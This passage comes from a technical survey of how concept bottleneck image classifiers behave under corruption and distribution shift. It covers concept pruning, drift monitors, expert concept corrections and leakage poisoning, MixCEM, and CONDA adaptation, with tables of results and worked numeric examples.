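| CUB | Label-free CBM | 206 of 329 | 39.7% | +3.2 | +4.4 |
| CUB | Post-hoc CBM | 84 of 112 | 50.8% | +1.8 | +3.9 |

On clean ImageNet images, the pruned models lost 0.2 to 0.5 points. On clean CUB images, DCBM lost 0.5 points, the label-free CBM lost 0.4, and the post-hoc CBM lost 1.6, only slightly less than it gained on corrupted images.

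Random subsets of concepts never beat the full model on corrupted images, so the gain comes from the choice of concepts and not from having fewer of them. The comparison is also fair because the researchers used the only method of fitting a new head that reproduced the original accuracy for all three models. Some of the other methods they tried produced a head that was worse than the original even with every concept available, and pruning would have looked much better against it.

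Pruning recovers only a small part of the accuracy lost to corruption. On ImageNet, corruption at severity 3 lowers DCBM's accuracy by about 25 points, and pruning recovers 1.3 of them. Pruning's best result is on CUB, where it recovers 9.5 of the roughly 41 points lost.

#### Whether the gain carries over to a new corruption

Developers will not know every corruption in advance, so Zhang, Prasse and colleagues recomputed d_k with one corruption left out, pruned the model, and tested it on that corruption. Averaged over all ten left-out corruptions, pruning still helped every model, by 1.2 points for DCBM on ImageNet, 9.0 points for DCBM on CUB, and 0.4 to 1.8 points for the other two models.

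This test is easier than facing a truly new fault, because most of the ten corruptions closely resemble others in the set. For example, leaving out random pixel dropout still leaves salt-and-pepper noise and structured pixel dropout. The similarity seems to matter, since rankings based on a single corruption correlated at only 0.65 to 0.71 with the ranking based on all ten.

#### What makes a concept fragile

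Image resolution partly explains which DCBM concepts stay stable. The most stable ones come from large, sharp crops of whole objects, and the least stable from thin, blurry slivers. Shrinking the crops used for stable concepts to 16 pixels on the short side raised the median d_k from 0.044 to 0.106.

Resolution explains only part of the benefit of pruning. With 200 concepts, choosing by d_k beat a random choice by 4.7 points. Choosing the largest crops, which requires no corrupted images, accounted for 2.5 of those points. Starting with a large set of concepts also helps, since pruning the full set to 200 gave 12.9 points higher accuracy on corrupted images than building a set of 200 directly.

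#### What pruning does not establish

The experiment measures whether the label is right. The researchers do not report how often the top concept changes after pruning, so they have not shown that the shorter explanations are more stable. The remaining concepts have lower shift scores, but they could still swap ranks.

A low d_k also doesn't show that a score is correct, because d_k measures stability. For the CUB attributes, the researchers could have compared the scores on corrupted images with the concept labels, but they measured only how far the scores moved.

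All the results come from one version of CLIP, and a different encoder could make other concepts fragile. The experiments also use only synthetic corruptions, applied one at a time, while real fog lowers contrast, wets the camera's glass and lengthens exposure times at once.

### Other corruption tests of concept models

Two other studies compare new kinds of concept model with older ones on corrupted images. One evaluates only the predicted labels, while the other also evaluates the explanations.

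Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, built a model that scores concepts separately for different regions of an image. CLIP picks the concepts most relevant to the image, a detector locates them, and a segmentation model cuts out those regions. The model then scores the concepts in each region and takes a weighted sum of the regions' evidence for each class.

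They tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 corruptions at five severities. Averaged over all 15, its error was about 36%, compared with 39% for a label-free CBM and 54% for a post-hoc CBM. It did better than the post-hoc CBM on every corruption. Against the label-free CBM, it won on 11, tied on fog, and lost on snow, brightness and pixelation:

| Corruption | Region-based model, error | Label-free CBM, error | Post-hoc CBM, error |
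|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 45.9% | 62.8% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 31.5% | 41.1% | 58.7% |
| Fog | 25.4% | 25.4% | 34.8% |
| Brightness | 24.0% | 17.4% | 32.1% |
| Pixelation | 48.4% | 40.7% | 56.2% |

Eisenberg and colleagues treat these results as supplementary evidence and make no general claim of robustness, which seems right given how much the outcome depends on the corruption. The test also doesn't cover the explanations. A region-based explanation can also fail if noise causes the detector to miss the object or the segmentation model to merge it with the background. Comparing the selected regions before and after corruption would show how often this happens.

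Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, do measure the explanations. Their model places pictures and concepts in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies, which have a few general concepts and many specific ones. Each concept has a cone that is wide for a general concept such as "animal" and narrow for a specific one such as "dog". The concept's activation is

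a = max(0, η − φ/ω),

where φ is the angle between the picture and the cone's axis, ω is half the cone's width, and η sets how strict the test is. A picture well inside the cone gets a high activation, and a picture far enough outside gets exactly 0. Small movements within a cone leave the concept active, and small movements far outside it leave the concept inactive.

On CIFAR-100-C, the average Jaccard overlap between the hyperbolic model's sets of active concepts before and after corruption stayed above 0.7 even at severity 5, about 0.35 higher than that of a label-free CBM. At severity 1, the hyperbolic model was also more accurate on 13 of the 15 corruptions.

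The overlap of 0.7 is not comparable with the 0.00 to 0.16 that Zhang, Prasse and colleagues found, because they compared only the five highest-ranked concepts, while Uyterlinde and colleagues count every active concept. Counting every concept raises the overlap because broad concepts are active in almost any photograph. For example, if two unrelated pictures each have 60 active concepts and share 40 broad ones, their overlap is 40/80, or 0.5. Uyterlinde and colleagues removed roughly the most general fifth of the concepts, which should reduce this effect. The overlap between different clean photographs would show how much of it remains.

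Their comparison with the label-free CBM is more informative because they set a threshold that gave both models the same average number of active concepts, so the hyperbolic model's advantage isn't due to having more active concepts. It could come from the hyperbolic space, the rule for activating concepts, or both, and the researchers acknowledge that their experiments don't fully separate the two.

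### Detecting that explanations have failed

A deployed system has no clean copy of a corrupted image to compare it with, so its operator needs another way to detect that the explanations have changed.

#### Why norms and entropy miss the change

Simple monitors measure the overall size of a model's activations (their norm) or how evenly the activations are spread (their entropy). Neither measure depends on which concept has which value. If noise changes the activations of three concepts from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the explanation changes but the norm and entropy stay the same.

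DCBM's activations always add up to 1 and are so nearly equal that their entropy is close to the maximum. At severity 5, the entropy changed by less than 0.001 and the Euclidean norm by less than 0.1%, even though the top concept had changed in 91% of ImageNet images. The other two models have no softmax to fix the sum of their activations, so a norm check might work better for them.

#### What a rank-based check would need

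Zhang, Prasse and colleagues recommend monitoring ranks instead, but leave the design of such a monitor to future work. The main difficulty in designing one is finding something to compare the new ranking with. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes two general approaches to detecting shifts, and both could work with ranks.

A window-level test compares a batch of new pictures with a reference set. If "black wings" is the top concept for 6% of the reference pictures but only 1% of the last thousand, something has changed. The test doesn't show which explanations are wrong, and the cause may be harmless, such as the arrival of a different species in spring.

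A sample-level test evaluates each picture separately. It could compare a picture's concept ranking with the usual ranking for its predicted class and flag large differences. This might catch a goldfinch whose top concept is "webbed feet". But it would also flag unusual birds that were described correctly, and it would miss a picture whose predicted class and concepts had both changed to those of another species.

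A simpler option for a fixed camera is to photograph the same reference objects every day and compare each day's concept ranking with the first day's. This recreates the paired test with real faults, though only for those objects.

Concept ranks alone are not enough either, because the prediction can change while the ranks stay the same. Suppose a head's evidence for "goldfinch" is the "black wings" score, and its evidence for "warbler" is three times the "yellow throat" score. If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, the head predicts goldfinch, by 2.0 to 1.5. If fog then lowers the "black wings" score to 1.2, the head predicts warbler, by 1.5 to 1.2, even though "black wings" still ranks above "yellow throat". A monitor should therefore also track the standardized scores.

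#### Comparing explanations with a classifier

One existing method tests for any difference between old and new explanations. *Explanation Shift* (2023) applies it to feature attributions, which measure how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. As *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes, the operator computes attributions for held-out reference data and for new data, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's ROC-AUC measures how far the explanations have shifted. In the 2023 experiments, this method tracked changes in a model's behaviour better than methods that monitored other kinds of shift.

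The approach resembles the discriminator for auditing probe datasets but uses explanations instead of embeddings. In a CBM, each concept's weight multiplied by its score is already an attribution, so the method should be easy to adapt. It doesn't need true labels, but without them it can't show whether the new explanations are wrong.

#### When the alarm relies on the broken part

Concept scores can also show what has changed in the data. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) tracks the parts of CLIP most closely associated with "yellow" and "convertible" in photographs of cars from different model years. Over the years, the contribution of these parts had a correlation of 0.85 with the true share of yellow cars and 0.71 with the true share of convertibles. The mix of cars changed in this example, but the images had no added corruption.

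Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a shift detector in *Failing Conceptually*. A CBM predicts the concepts in a reference set and in a new set, and a statistical test compares the two sets of predictions for each concept. The detector reports a shift if at least one concept differs significantly. It then ranks the concepts by a concept shift score, which is each concept's test statistic divided by the sum of the statistics for all concepts. If the statistics for shape, scale and rotation are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.05, the score for scale is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

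The detector was tested on simple drawings of squares, ellipses and hearts in different sizes and positions, where the model's task was to name the shape. When the mix of sizes was altered, the detector detected the change and ranked "scale" first. Detectors that monitored only the predicted shape usually missed this change, because size doesn't affect the right answer.

When Gaussian noise was added to the images, the detector indicated that all the concepts had shifted, especially "scale" and "rotation", even though noise doesn't resize or rotate a drawing. The detector correctly detected that the images had changed, but its explanation was wrong because the concept predictor had failed.

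Measuring accuracy on clean drawings would not have revealed the problem in advance. The model predicted rotation correctly for only 52% of clean drawings (with 40 possible angles), but scale correctly for all of them. The concept shift score always adds up to 1 across the concepts, so it shows which concept's predictions changed most, but not whether any changed much.

A developer can screen out some unreliable concept predictors before deployment. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a check that combines the concept predictor of one model with the head of another. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the original predictor and head had adapted to each other through leakage or other misuse of the concept scores. A small drop is less conclusive, because two models trained on the same images may have learned the same shortcut. The check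 also doesn't show how the predictor will behave on noisy images.

After an alarm, the most direct way to find the cause is to have people label some of the new pictures. Suppose the share of birds scored as having black wings falls from 30% to 12%. If people find black wings in 13 of 100 randomly chosen new pictures, the mix of birds has probably changed and the scores still reflect it. If they find black wings in 31, the mix has changed little and the concept predictor is failing.

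## Correcting concepts by hand on shifted inputs

People who check a CBM's concepts on new pictures can also fix the mistakes they find. Developers often give this as a reason to choose a CBM over a standard network.

### How a correction works

An intervention has four steps:

1. The model scores the concepts in a picture and predicts a label.
2. The expert compares the scores with the picture and finds a mistake, such as a low score for "black wings" on a goldfinch.
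3. The software overwrites that score. If scores are probabilities, it enters 1 for "present" or 0 for "absent". Unbounded scores have no natural maximum, so developers usually enter the 95th or 5th percentile of that concept's scores, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes.
4. The head computes the label again from the new list of scores.

Correcting concepts by hand should help most on shifted inputs. Low-level shifts such as noise mainly damage the step from pixels to concepts, while the rule that links concepts to labels stays valid. Correcting every concept should therefore make the model as accurate on noisy images as it is on clean images with the same corrections. A person can often supply these corrections, as when a radiologist can still read a grainy X-ray that a network gets wrong.

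Experiments usually simulate the expert by copying the dataset's concept labels, often in random order. On CUB, they correct related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, which gives 28 groups. CUB gives every picture of a species the same concept labels, so correcting all 28 groups nearly identifies the species. Accuracy near 100% at that point is therefore unremarkable. The speed at which accuracy rises is more informative, as is whether noisy pictures reach the same final accuracy as clean ones.

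### Leakage poisoning

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran this comparison in a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They added salt-and-pepper noise by changing up to 10% of a picture's colour values to their minimum or maximum. The table gives label accuracy on CUB.

| Model | Picture still affects the label after full correction | Noisy, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, all corrected |
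|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | No | 14.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Probabilistic CBM | No | 6.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Hybrid CBM | Yes | 9.0% | 98.1% | 93.3% |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM | Yes | 4.3% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | Yes | 9.7% | 98.8% | 96.1% |
| Intervention-aware CEM (IntCEM) | Yes | 11.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

A hybrid CBM has unnamed units alongside its concept scores, and IntCEM is a CEM trained on simulated corrections. Correcting every concept brings the plain and probabilistic CBMs to the same accuracy on noisy pictures as on clean ones. The other four models fall short by between 0.2 percentage points (IntCEM) and 38 points (the hybrid post-hoc CBM).

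Once the expert has set every concept score in a plain concept bottleneck model (CBM), the head receives the same ones and zeros whether the photograph was clean or noisy.

A CEM works differently. For each concept it computes a "present" vector e⁺ and an "absent" vector e⁻ from the picture, and mixes them according to the probability p that the concept is present. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) writes this as

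e(x) = p(x) · e⁺(x) + (1 − p(x)) · e⁻(x).

A correction changes p, but both vectors still depend on the picture x. Here is an invented example for "black wings" in which the first number in each vector represents the wings and the second carries a hint about the species that no concept covers:

| Picture | e⁺ | e⁻ | Predicted p | Mixed vector | After setting p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | 0.9 | (1.6, 1) | (2, 1) |
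| Noisy | (2, −1) | (−2, −1) | 0.3 | (−0.8, −1) | (2, −1) |

The correction restores the first number but leaves the second one wrong. If the head relies on the second number, it can still choose the wrong species after the expert has corrected every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. When they plotted a CEM's concept vectors in two dimensions, the vectors for clean and noisy pictures formed separate clusters both before and after full correction.

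*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) found the same problem with much heavier noise, created by averaging each image with random Gaussian values. Models with an unrestricted path around the concepts did not recover even when every concept was correct. The paper's own design restricts how much information can bypass the concepts by combining a limited number of label predictors, called experts.

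### What a correction should guarantee

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After an expert corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that knows only those concepts. In symbols,

E_test[ I(x, S, c_S)_y ] ≥ E_data[ P(y | c_S) ].

S is the set of corrected concepts, and c_S contains their true values. I(x, S, c_S)_y is the probability that the corrected model gives to the true label y, and P(y | c_S) is the probability of that label given the corrected concepts alone. The left side is an average over the test data, which may be shifted, and the right side is one over the real data distribution. The condition should hold for every test distribution and every choice of S.

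Suppose the corrected concepts narrow the answer to four equally likely species. Someone guessing among them without seeing the picture would be right 25% of the time. If a model that uses the picture does worse, the picture is lowering its accuracy.

Nobody can compute the right side exactly for real photographs, so the researchers trained a small network to predict the label from true concepts, with a random quarter of them hidden. The network rarely saw cases in which most concepts were hidden, so it probably underestimates how accurately a few concepts can predict the label. With 20% of the CUB groups known, it predicted the label correctly only 9% of the time, and a model can exceed that figure but still fall short of the true value.

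#### The conflict with incomplete concept lists

A plain CBM meets this standard when the concept list is complete. AwA2-Incomplete, made to study incomplete lists, keeps nine of the 85 concepts in a dataset of 50 animal species. Nine concepts such as "stripes" and "flippers" are not enough to identify all the species, so an accurate model also has to use other information from the picture, and keep using it after each correction. When the picture is noisy, however, that other information is corrupted.

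Closing the extra path, which carries information beyond the listed concepts, lowers accuracy on clean pictures. On CUB-Incomplete, which keeps 22 of the 112 concepts, the plain CBM was 56% accurate, while the CEM, which has such a path, was 74% accurate. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also reports that models with an extra path are much more accurate when the concept list is incomplete, so developers have a strong reason to keep the path open.

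### MixCEM: closing the extra path when the model is unsure

The proposed solution, the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM), is meant to use the extra information on familiar pictures and drop it on unfamiliar ones.

Each concept has two global vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". The model learns them in training, and they are the same for every picture. A linear layer on top of the backbone also produces two residual vectors that do depend on the picture. MixCEM adds each residual to its global vector after shrinking it:

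c⁺(x) = global⁺ + (1 − H(p)) · residual⁺(x),

with the same formula for "absent". H(p) is the entropy of the concept prediction, which measures how unsure the model is about that one concept:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and 1 when p is 0.5. (The entropy that failed as an alarm in the corruption tests measured something else, namely how evenly activations were spread over all the concepts.)

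If the model gives "black wings" a probability of 0.99, the entropy is about 0.08, so 92% of the residual gets through. At 0.6, the entropy is about 0.97, so only 3% gets through. In the example above, suppose the global "present" vector is (2, 0) and the noisy picture adds a residual of (0, −1). After the expert sets "black wings" to present, the head receives (2, −0.92) if the model's original probability was 0.99, but (2, −0.03) if it was 0.6. The gate has to keep using the original probability, because a corrected probability of 1 has no entropy and would let the whole residual through.

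Neural networks are often overconfident, so to support the gate, the researchers calibrate each concept with Platt scaling after training. This replaces p = σ(z) with σ(az + b), where z is the raw score, σ is the function that turns it into a probability, and a and b are fitted on validation pictures. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, for instance, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91, and the share of the residual that the gate lets through falls from 92% to 56%.

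MixCEM also drops residuals at random during training, so the head learns to work without them. At test time, it averages predictions from 50 random versions of the concept layer.

The training loss has three parts:

L = L_task(y, f(g(x))) + λ_c · BCE(c, p) + λ_p · L_task(y, f(c̄)).

The first part penalizes wrong labels and the second penalizes wrong concept predictions. The third, called the prior error, penalizes wrong labels that the head predicts from c̄, which contains only global vectors chosen according to the true concepts. It trains the head for when an expert has corrected every concept and the head receives no residual. λ_c and λ_p weight the second and third parts, respectively.

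### Results on shifted pictures

The researchers tested MixCEM on complete and incomplete versions of CUB and AwA2, on CIFAR-10 with 143 concepts labelled by CLIP, and on CelebA, a set of face photographs. The next table gives accuracy on noisy CUB pictures as the simulated expert corrects more concept groups. The last column gives the accuracy of the small network that takes only the corrected concepts as input.

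| Groups corrected | Plain CBM | CEM | IntCEM | MixCEM | Concepts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 9.7% | 11.0% | 17.3% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 38.3% | 32.6% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 9.3% |
| 40% | 77.6% | 68.3% | 90.3% | 90.8% | 49.5% |

MixCEM is the most accurate model with few or no corrections, but IntCEM is nearly as accurate once 40% of the concepts are corrected. When the concept list is complete, training on simulated corrections seems to achieve most of what MixCEM does.

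The differences are larger when concepts are missing. On noisy AwA2-Incomplete pictures, correcting all nine concepts raised MixCEM's accuracy from 17% to 84%. Its reported improvement was up to about 48% over CEM and 41% over IntCEM. The recovery was partial, since the same corrections on clean pictures brought MixCEM to 98%.

Without an expert to correct concepts, MixCEM has a modest advantage over CEM on noisy images. With 5% noise on CUB-Incomplete, MixCEM classified 29.69% of images correctly and CEM 24.08%, compared with about 74% for both on clean images. The advantage disappeared above 10% noise, although MixCEM still responded better to corrections.

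MixCEM mostly stayed near or above the concepts-only network. The exceptions were CIFAR-10 and a short stretch of the CelebA curve, both of which the researchers attribute to noisy concept labels. This is plausible for CIFAR-10, because the simulated expert there repeats CLIP's ratings.

The pattern also held for blurred, shrunken, rotated and rescaled pictures. When the researchers reduced pictures to a quarter of their size and corrected all concepts, MixCEM led CEM and IntCEM by up to about 20 points. In another test, models learned to predict whether the sum of 11 handwritten digits exceeded a threshold, with only five of the digits labelled as concepts. The researchers then replaced the handwritten digits with photographed house numbers. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's ROC-AUC was about 31 points above CEM's, 7 above IntCEM's and 3 above the probabilistic CBM's.

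#### When the background changes

On TravelingBirds, the dataset that gives each species a new type of background in the test, MixCEM did better than the other models when the concept list was incomplete, both with and without corrections, and it led IntCEM by more than 10 points when all concepts were corrected. But with the complete list and no corrections, the probabilistic, plain and hybrid CBMs were all more accurate than MixCEM on the new backgrounds.

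The researchers suggest that fixed concept vectors, like those in the probabilistic CBM, prevent a model from passing background information to the head. That would also explain the plain CBM's lead, but not the hybrid CBM's, since the hybrid's unnamed units can carry background information.

### Does uncertainty rise when the concepts fail?

MixCEM's gate helps only if the model's concept predictions become less certain on unfamiliar pictures. The direct evidence that this happens comes from a CEM, whose concept predictions had clearly higher entropy on noisy CUB pictures than on clean ones.

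A change of background or of attribute combinations may not make the model less confident. If a model infers "yellow belly" from black wings, it may give that concept a probability of 0.99 for a black-winged bird with a white belly, and the gate then lets almost the whole residual through. Calibration may not prevent this, because it uses validation pictures from the same source as the training data, in which the shortcut works. The gate can also shut out useful information, because a concept that is hard to recognize even on clean pictures will often have a probability near 0.5.

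The gate may also matter less than its place in the design suggests. In the researchers' ablations, a low weight on the prior error clearly made corrections less effective on clean and noisy pictures. Leaving out calibration hurt results on noisy CUB-Incomplete and AwA2-Incomplete pictures, but MixCEM still reached high accuracy after corrections. On CelebA, it did better without calibration. Random dropping made little difference on CUB-Incomplete and helped on CelebA. Much of the gain may therefore come from training the head to work with fully corrected concepts.

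A developer with some labelled pictures from the new setting can check the assumption by counting how many wrong concept predictions are confident, for example above 0.95 or below 0.05. If many are, a gate based on entropy will not protect the model.

### Can the expert still see the concept?

The simulated expert can correctly answer every question about a noisy picture. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that MixCEM may fail to block poisoned information if a shift makes a concept unrecognizable to people, because nobody can then correct the concept.

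Some concepts can't be seen even in a clear photograph, such as "fierce" and "solitary", two of the nine concepts in AwA2-Incomplete. A person can answer those for a noisy photograph only by recognizing the animal first, and could then name it directly instead of correcting concepts. The same is true of the bird attributes in CUB when the label describes the species and the photograph doesn't show the attribute. Part of the accuracy regained in these experiments therefore comes from the person's knowledge of the species.

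Real corrections also contain mistakes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares perfect corrections with those of human experts and a language model on a task that uses seven concepts to classify made-up robots. A CBM that was 84% accurate without corrections reached 97% when perfect corrections covered all seven concepts, 91% with the experts' corrections and 88% with the language model's. A probabilistic CBM started at 88% and fell to 85% with the experts' corrections. It gave nearly every robot the same label, and correcting its concepts rarely changed the label. Fixed concept vectors keep noise out, but they don't guarantee that a correction changes the head's output.

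Experts will probably make more mistakes on degraded pictures. A realistic test would show them the shifted pictures, let them answer "can't tell", and use their answers in place of the dataset's labels.

### Corrections that make the prediction worse

Later work has focused on experts correcting only some of the concepts. In his 2026 defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga generalizes MixCEM's prior error into a loss that any concept model can use. It penalizes the label errors a model makes when every concept has its true value. With this loss, a hybrid CBM that had gained nothing from corrections began to respond to them. He concedes that leakage may severely affect corrections under distribution shift, and he does not try to refute that concern.

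One of his experiments shows that a good response to corrections doesn't prove that a model's concept scores are meaningful. He trained an ordinary network with the new loss but without the usual loss for predicting concepts, and it too became more accurate as he overwrote selected units with true concept values. Yet those units predicted their concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a CBM with ordinary concept training.

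*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, found that the new loss does not make partial corrections safe. The paper proved that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when a model nearly meets the proposed conditions for benign leakage.

The harm can arise when a model often misses a concept in a certain kind of picture and the head has learned to compensate using the extra information. Correcting the concept removes the error but leaves the compensation in place. Partial corrections can also create combinations that never occurred in training. For example, if black wings and a black tail always occur together, correcting only the wings gives the head an input with one but not the other. The correction itself then causes a small distribution shift, even on a clean photograph.

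Verghese and colleagues tested whether correcting concepts can make predictions worse on ordinary CUB pictures. They drew 80 sets of 50 concepts, trained hybrid CBMs on each, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without a special loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the models' average error measure by 0.0198. The loss for full correction prevented this increase, but in 91.2% of the orders the model was still worse at some point than it had been with no corrections. An additional loss, which penalizes any single correction that makes the prediction worse, lowered this share to 51.4%. Label accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78% throughout.

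The harm behind these percentages was small. With the loss for full correction, the error measure rose by an average of only 0.0054 at the worst point during correction, and the additional loss cut this to 0.0004. The harm was greater when the chosen concepts explained less of the label. The experiment used clean pictures, so the rates may differ when noise has already corrupted the extra information.

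As another remedy, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* adds a shared set of hidden classes to a CEM, so that correcting one concept also changes the probabilities of the others. This made corrections more effective in its tests on CUB, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The method could also avoid the black-winged bird with the wrong tail, provided that wings and tails still go together in the new pictures. A concept-level shift may break that link, and an expert's correct answer about the wings would then introduce a mistake about the tail.

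## Repairing a concept model for shifted data

Correcting concepts by hand requires an expert to review every picture. A developer can instead change the model to work better on all pictures from the new setting. The options depend on whether the developer has unlabelled pictures from that setting, knows that the model relies on a misleading concept, or has only the training data.

### With unlabelled pictures from the new setting

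Choi and colleagues designed their adaptation method, CONDA, with one step for each of the three failures in their taxonomy. It leaves the backbone frozen and needs the average and covariance of each class's concept scores on the original training pictures, but not the pictures themselves.

The new pictures have no labels, so a zero-shot classifier and a linear probe, both on the same backbone as the concept model, each predict a class for every picture. The more confident prediction becomes the picture's pseudo-label. CONDA then adapts the model to one batch of pictures, predicts that batch's labels, and carries the changes over to the next batch.

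**Aligning the concept scores.** The first step moves the concept vectors so that each picture's scores look typical of its pseudo-label. It minimizes

average of log(D_own / D_other) + λ‖C − C₀‖².

D_own is the distance between the picture's scores and the original average for its pseudo-labelled class, and D_other is the average distance to the other classes. Both are squared Mahalanobis distances, which account for how much a class's scores normally vary. C holds the adapted concept vectors and C₀ holds the original ones. A larger λ keeps the two closer together.

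Suppose the "black wings" score used to average 2.0 for goldfinches and −1.0 for warblers, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both, and noise has lowered one goldfinch's score to 1.0. Then D_own is (1.0/0.5)² = 4, D_other is (2.0/0.5)² = 16, and the logarithm of their ratio is −1.4. If a small turn of the vector raised the score to 1.8, the logarithm would fall to −5.3.

The second step refits the head to predict the pseudo-labels from the new scores, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights near zero.

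CONDA's third step learns a few new concept vectors, five in the main experiments, and a small head for them. It adds this head's output to that of the main head. The training loss penalizes similarity between the new vectors and between new and old ones. It also favors vectors that strongly match a group of pictures, which should make them easier to name.

#### Where accuracy improved

The experiments cover five shifts. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain corrupted pictures, and Waterbirds swaps the backgrounds of land and water birds. In this version of MetaShift, the training images show cats on sofas or beds and dogs near benches or bikes, while the test images show both animals on shelves. Camelyon17 contains tissue images for detecting cancer, and its test images come from a different hospital. The backbones are versions of CLIP, including one trained to resist small perturbations (for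 the CIFAR data) and one for medical images (for Camelyon17).

The table gives accuracy on the shifted data, averaged over classes, before and after adaptation. The "learned" CBM finds unnamed concept vectors by maximizing accuracy.

| Shifted data | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Post-hoc CBM | Label-free CBM | Learned CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 66.7% | 84.1% | 82.6% → 84.4% | 81.2% → 84.6% | 89.8% → 85.1% |
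| CIFAR-100-C | 51.9% | 55.3% | 51.5% → 53.9% | 52.2% → 54.8% | 72.3% → 70.8% |
| Waterbirds | 61.1% | 54.1% | 32.0% → 60.7% | 46.2% → 62.7% | 45.0% → 61.1% |
| MetaShift | 94.7% | 80.4% | 84.5% → 93.7% | 83.7% → 93.9% | 90.5% → 93.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 84.6% | 93.7% | 89.7% → 91.2% | 91.8% → 93.2% | 95.0% → 92.5% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 28%" matches the post-hoc CBM's rise of 28.7 percentage points on Waterbirds. Every bird in that test set appears on the background that indicated the other class before the shift, so the unadapted model does worse than chance. Swapping the unadapted model's two labels would have given 68% accuracy, more than CONDA achieved. On the other four shifts, the post-hoc and label-free CBMs gained between 1.4 and 10.2 points.

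Adaptation mostly makes a CBM behave more like the classifiers that supply the pseudo-labels, a zero-shot classifier and a linear probe. On the CIFAR data and Camelyon17, the learned CBM was already more accurate than both, and adaptation made it worse. Adaptation did much more harm when Choi and colleagues added severe noise to the MetaShift pictures. The first two steps of CONDA reduced the post-hoc CBM's accuracy from 89% to 68%, while the zero-shot classifier was 71% accurate and the linear probe 84%. The main CIFAR tests use corruption at severity 2 of 5 because severity 5 made the pseudo-labels too poor.

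Better pseudo-labels make the adapted model more accurate. A method that also compares each picture with its nearest neighbours raised the adapted post-hoc CBM from 84.4% to 90.1% on CIFAR-10-C. With perfect labels, accuracy reached 95% on Waterbirds and 97% on CIFAR-100-C, which the researchers treat as an upper bound. However, CONDA adapts to each batch before predicting it, so with perfect labels the model has already trained on the answers. The CIFAR-100-C figure can't be a realistic target, since the same type of CBM was only 66% accurate on clean pictures.

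The ablations support matching the repair to the type of shift. Under low-level shift, aligning the scores was the most useful step and did better alone than all three steps together. Under concept-level shift, alignment had little effect, and refitting the head alone did about as well as the full method, or better. (The paper's text and its figure caption name different CBMs for this experiment.) Adding concepts after the other two steps raised accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 94.6% on MetaShift and from 81.9% to 82.3% on noisy CIFAR-10 images.

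#### Whether the old names still fit

Alignment assumes that a class has the same concepts in the new setting as in the old one. This is reasonable when the shift is noise, but not when the background changes, as in a photo of a duck on a lawn. Waterbirds had high "water" scores in the old setting, so alignment rewards a "water" vector that gives this duck a high score too. The score would then respond to the duck while still being labeled "water". In the Waterbirds ablations, the accuracy of the worse class fell almost to zero when alignment was the only step and λ was below 1.

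Refitting the head does not change what the concept scores mean, but it can replace one shortcut with another. After adaptation on Waterbirds, land concepts counted as evidence for "waterbird". Choi and colleagues present this as a success because the explanation reflects the correlations in the new data. The explanation does describe the adapted model accurately, but a user who wants birds classified by their features has gained little, and the model could fail again if waterbirds are once more pictured on water. On MetaShift, shelf concepts became evidence for both "cat" and "dog", even though every test picture contains a shelf.

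The third step looks more promising. The original list for Waterbirds had no bird concepts, and an automatic naming method labelled three of the five new vectors "feathers", "wings" and "beak". The researchers use the same method for adapted vectors. CLIP rates every picture for each candidate name, and the method picks the name whose ratings have the highest cosine similarity to the vector's scores, if that similarity is above 0.8.

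This threshold is weak evidence, because the ratings are all positive and don't vary much, which inflates cosine similarity just as it did for the noisy embeddings. Suppose CLIP rates two pictures 0.16 and 0.20 for "beak", while the vector scores them 4 and 3. The vector ranks the pictures in the opposite order, but the cosine similarity is 0.97. Choi and colleagues also don't compare the adapted scores with true concept labels, so the evidence that the names fit comes entirely from CLIP. Even by their own measure, the names fitted best with four new concepts on Waterbirds, while accuracy was highest with five.

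### With a known misleading concept

If a developer can see that a CBM uses "cat" to recognize beds, the obvious repair is to delete the weight between them. A test of this repair uses another version of MetaShift, originally from the post-hoc CBM study. The model sorts pictures into five classes, such as airplanes, cows and beds. In training, one class appears with a misleading object, such as a cat on the bed, and in the test it appears with a different one. The experimenters set the misleading concept's contribution to that class to zero, without retraining the model.

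*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* repeated this test with a linear CBM and its own non-linear design, the Hoeffding CBM (HCBM). Both models used an average of ten concepts per class.

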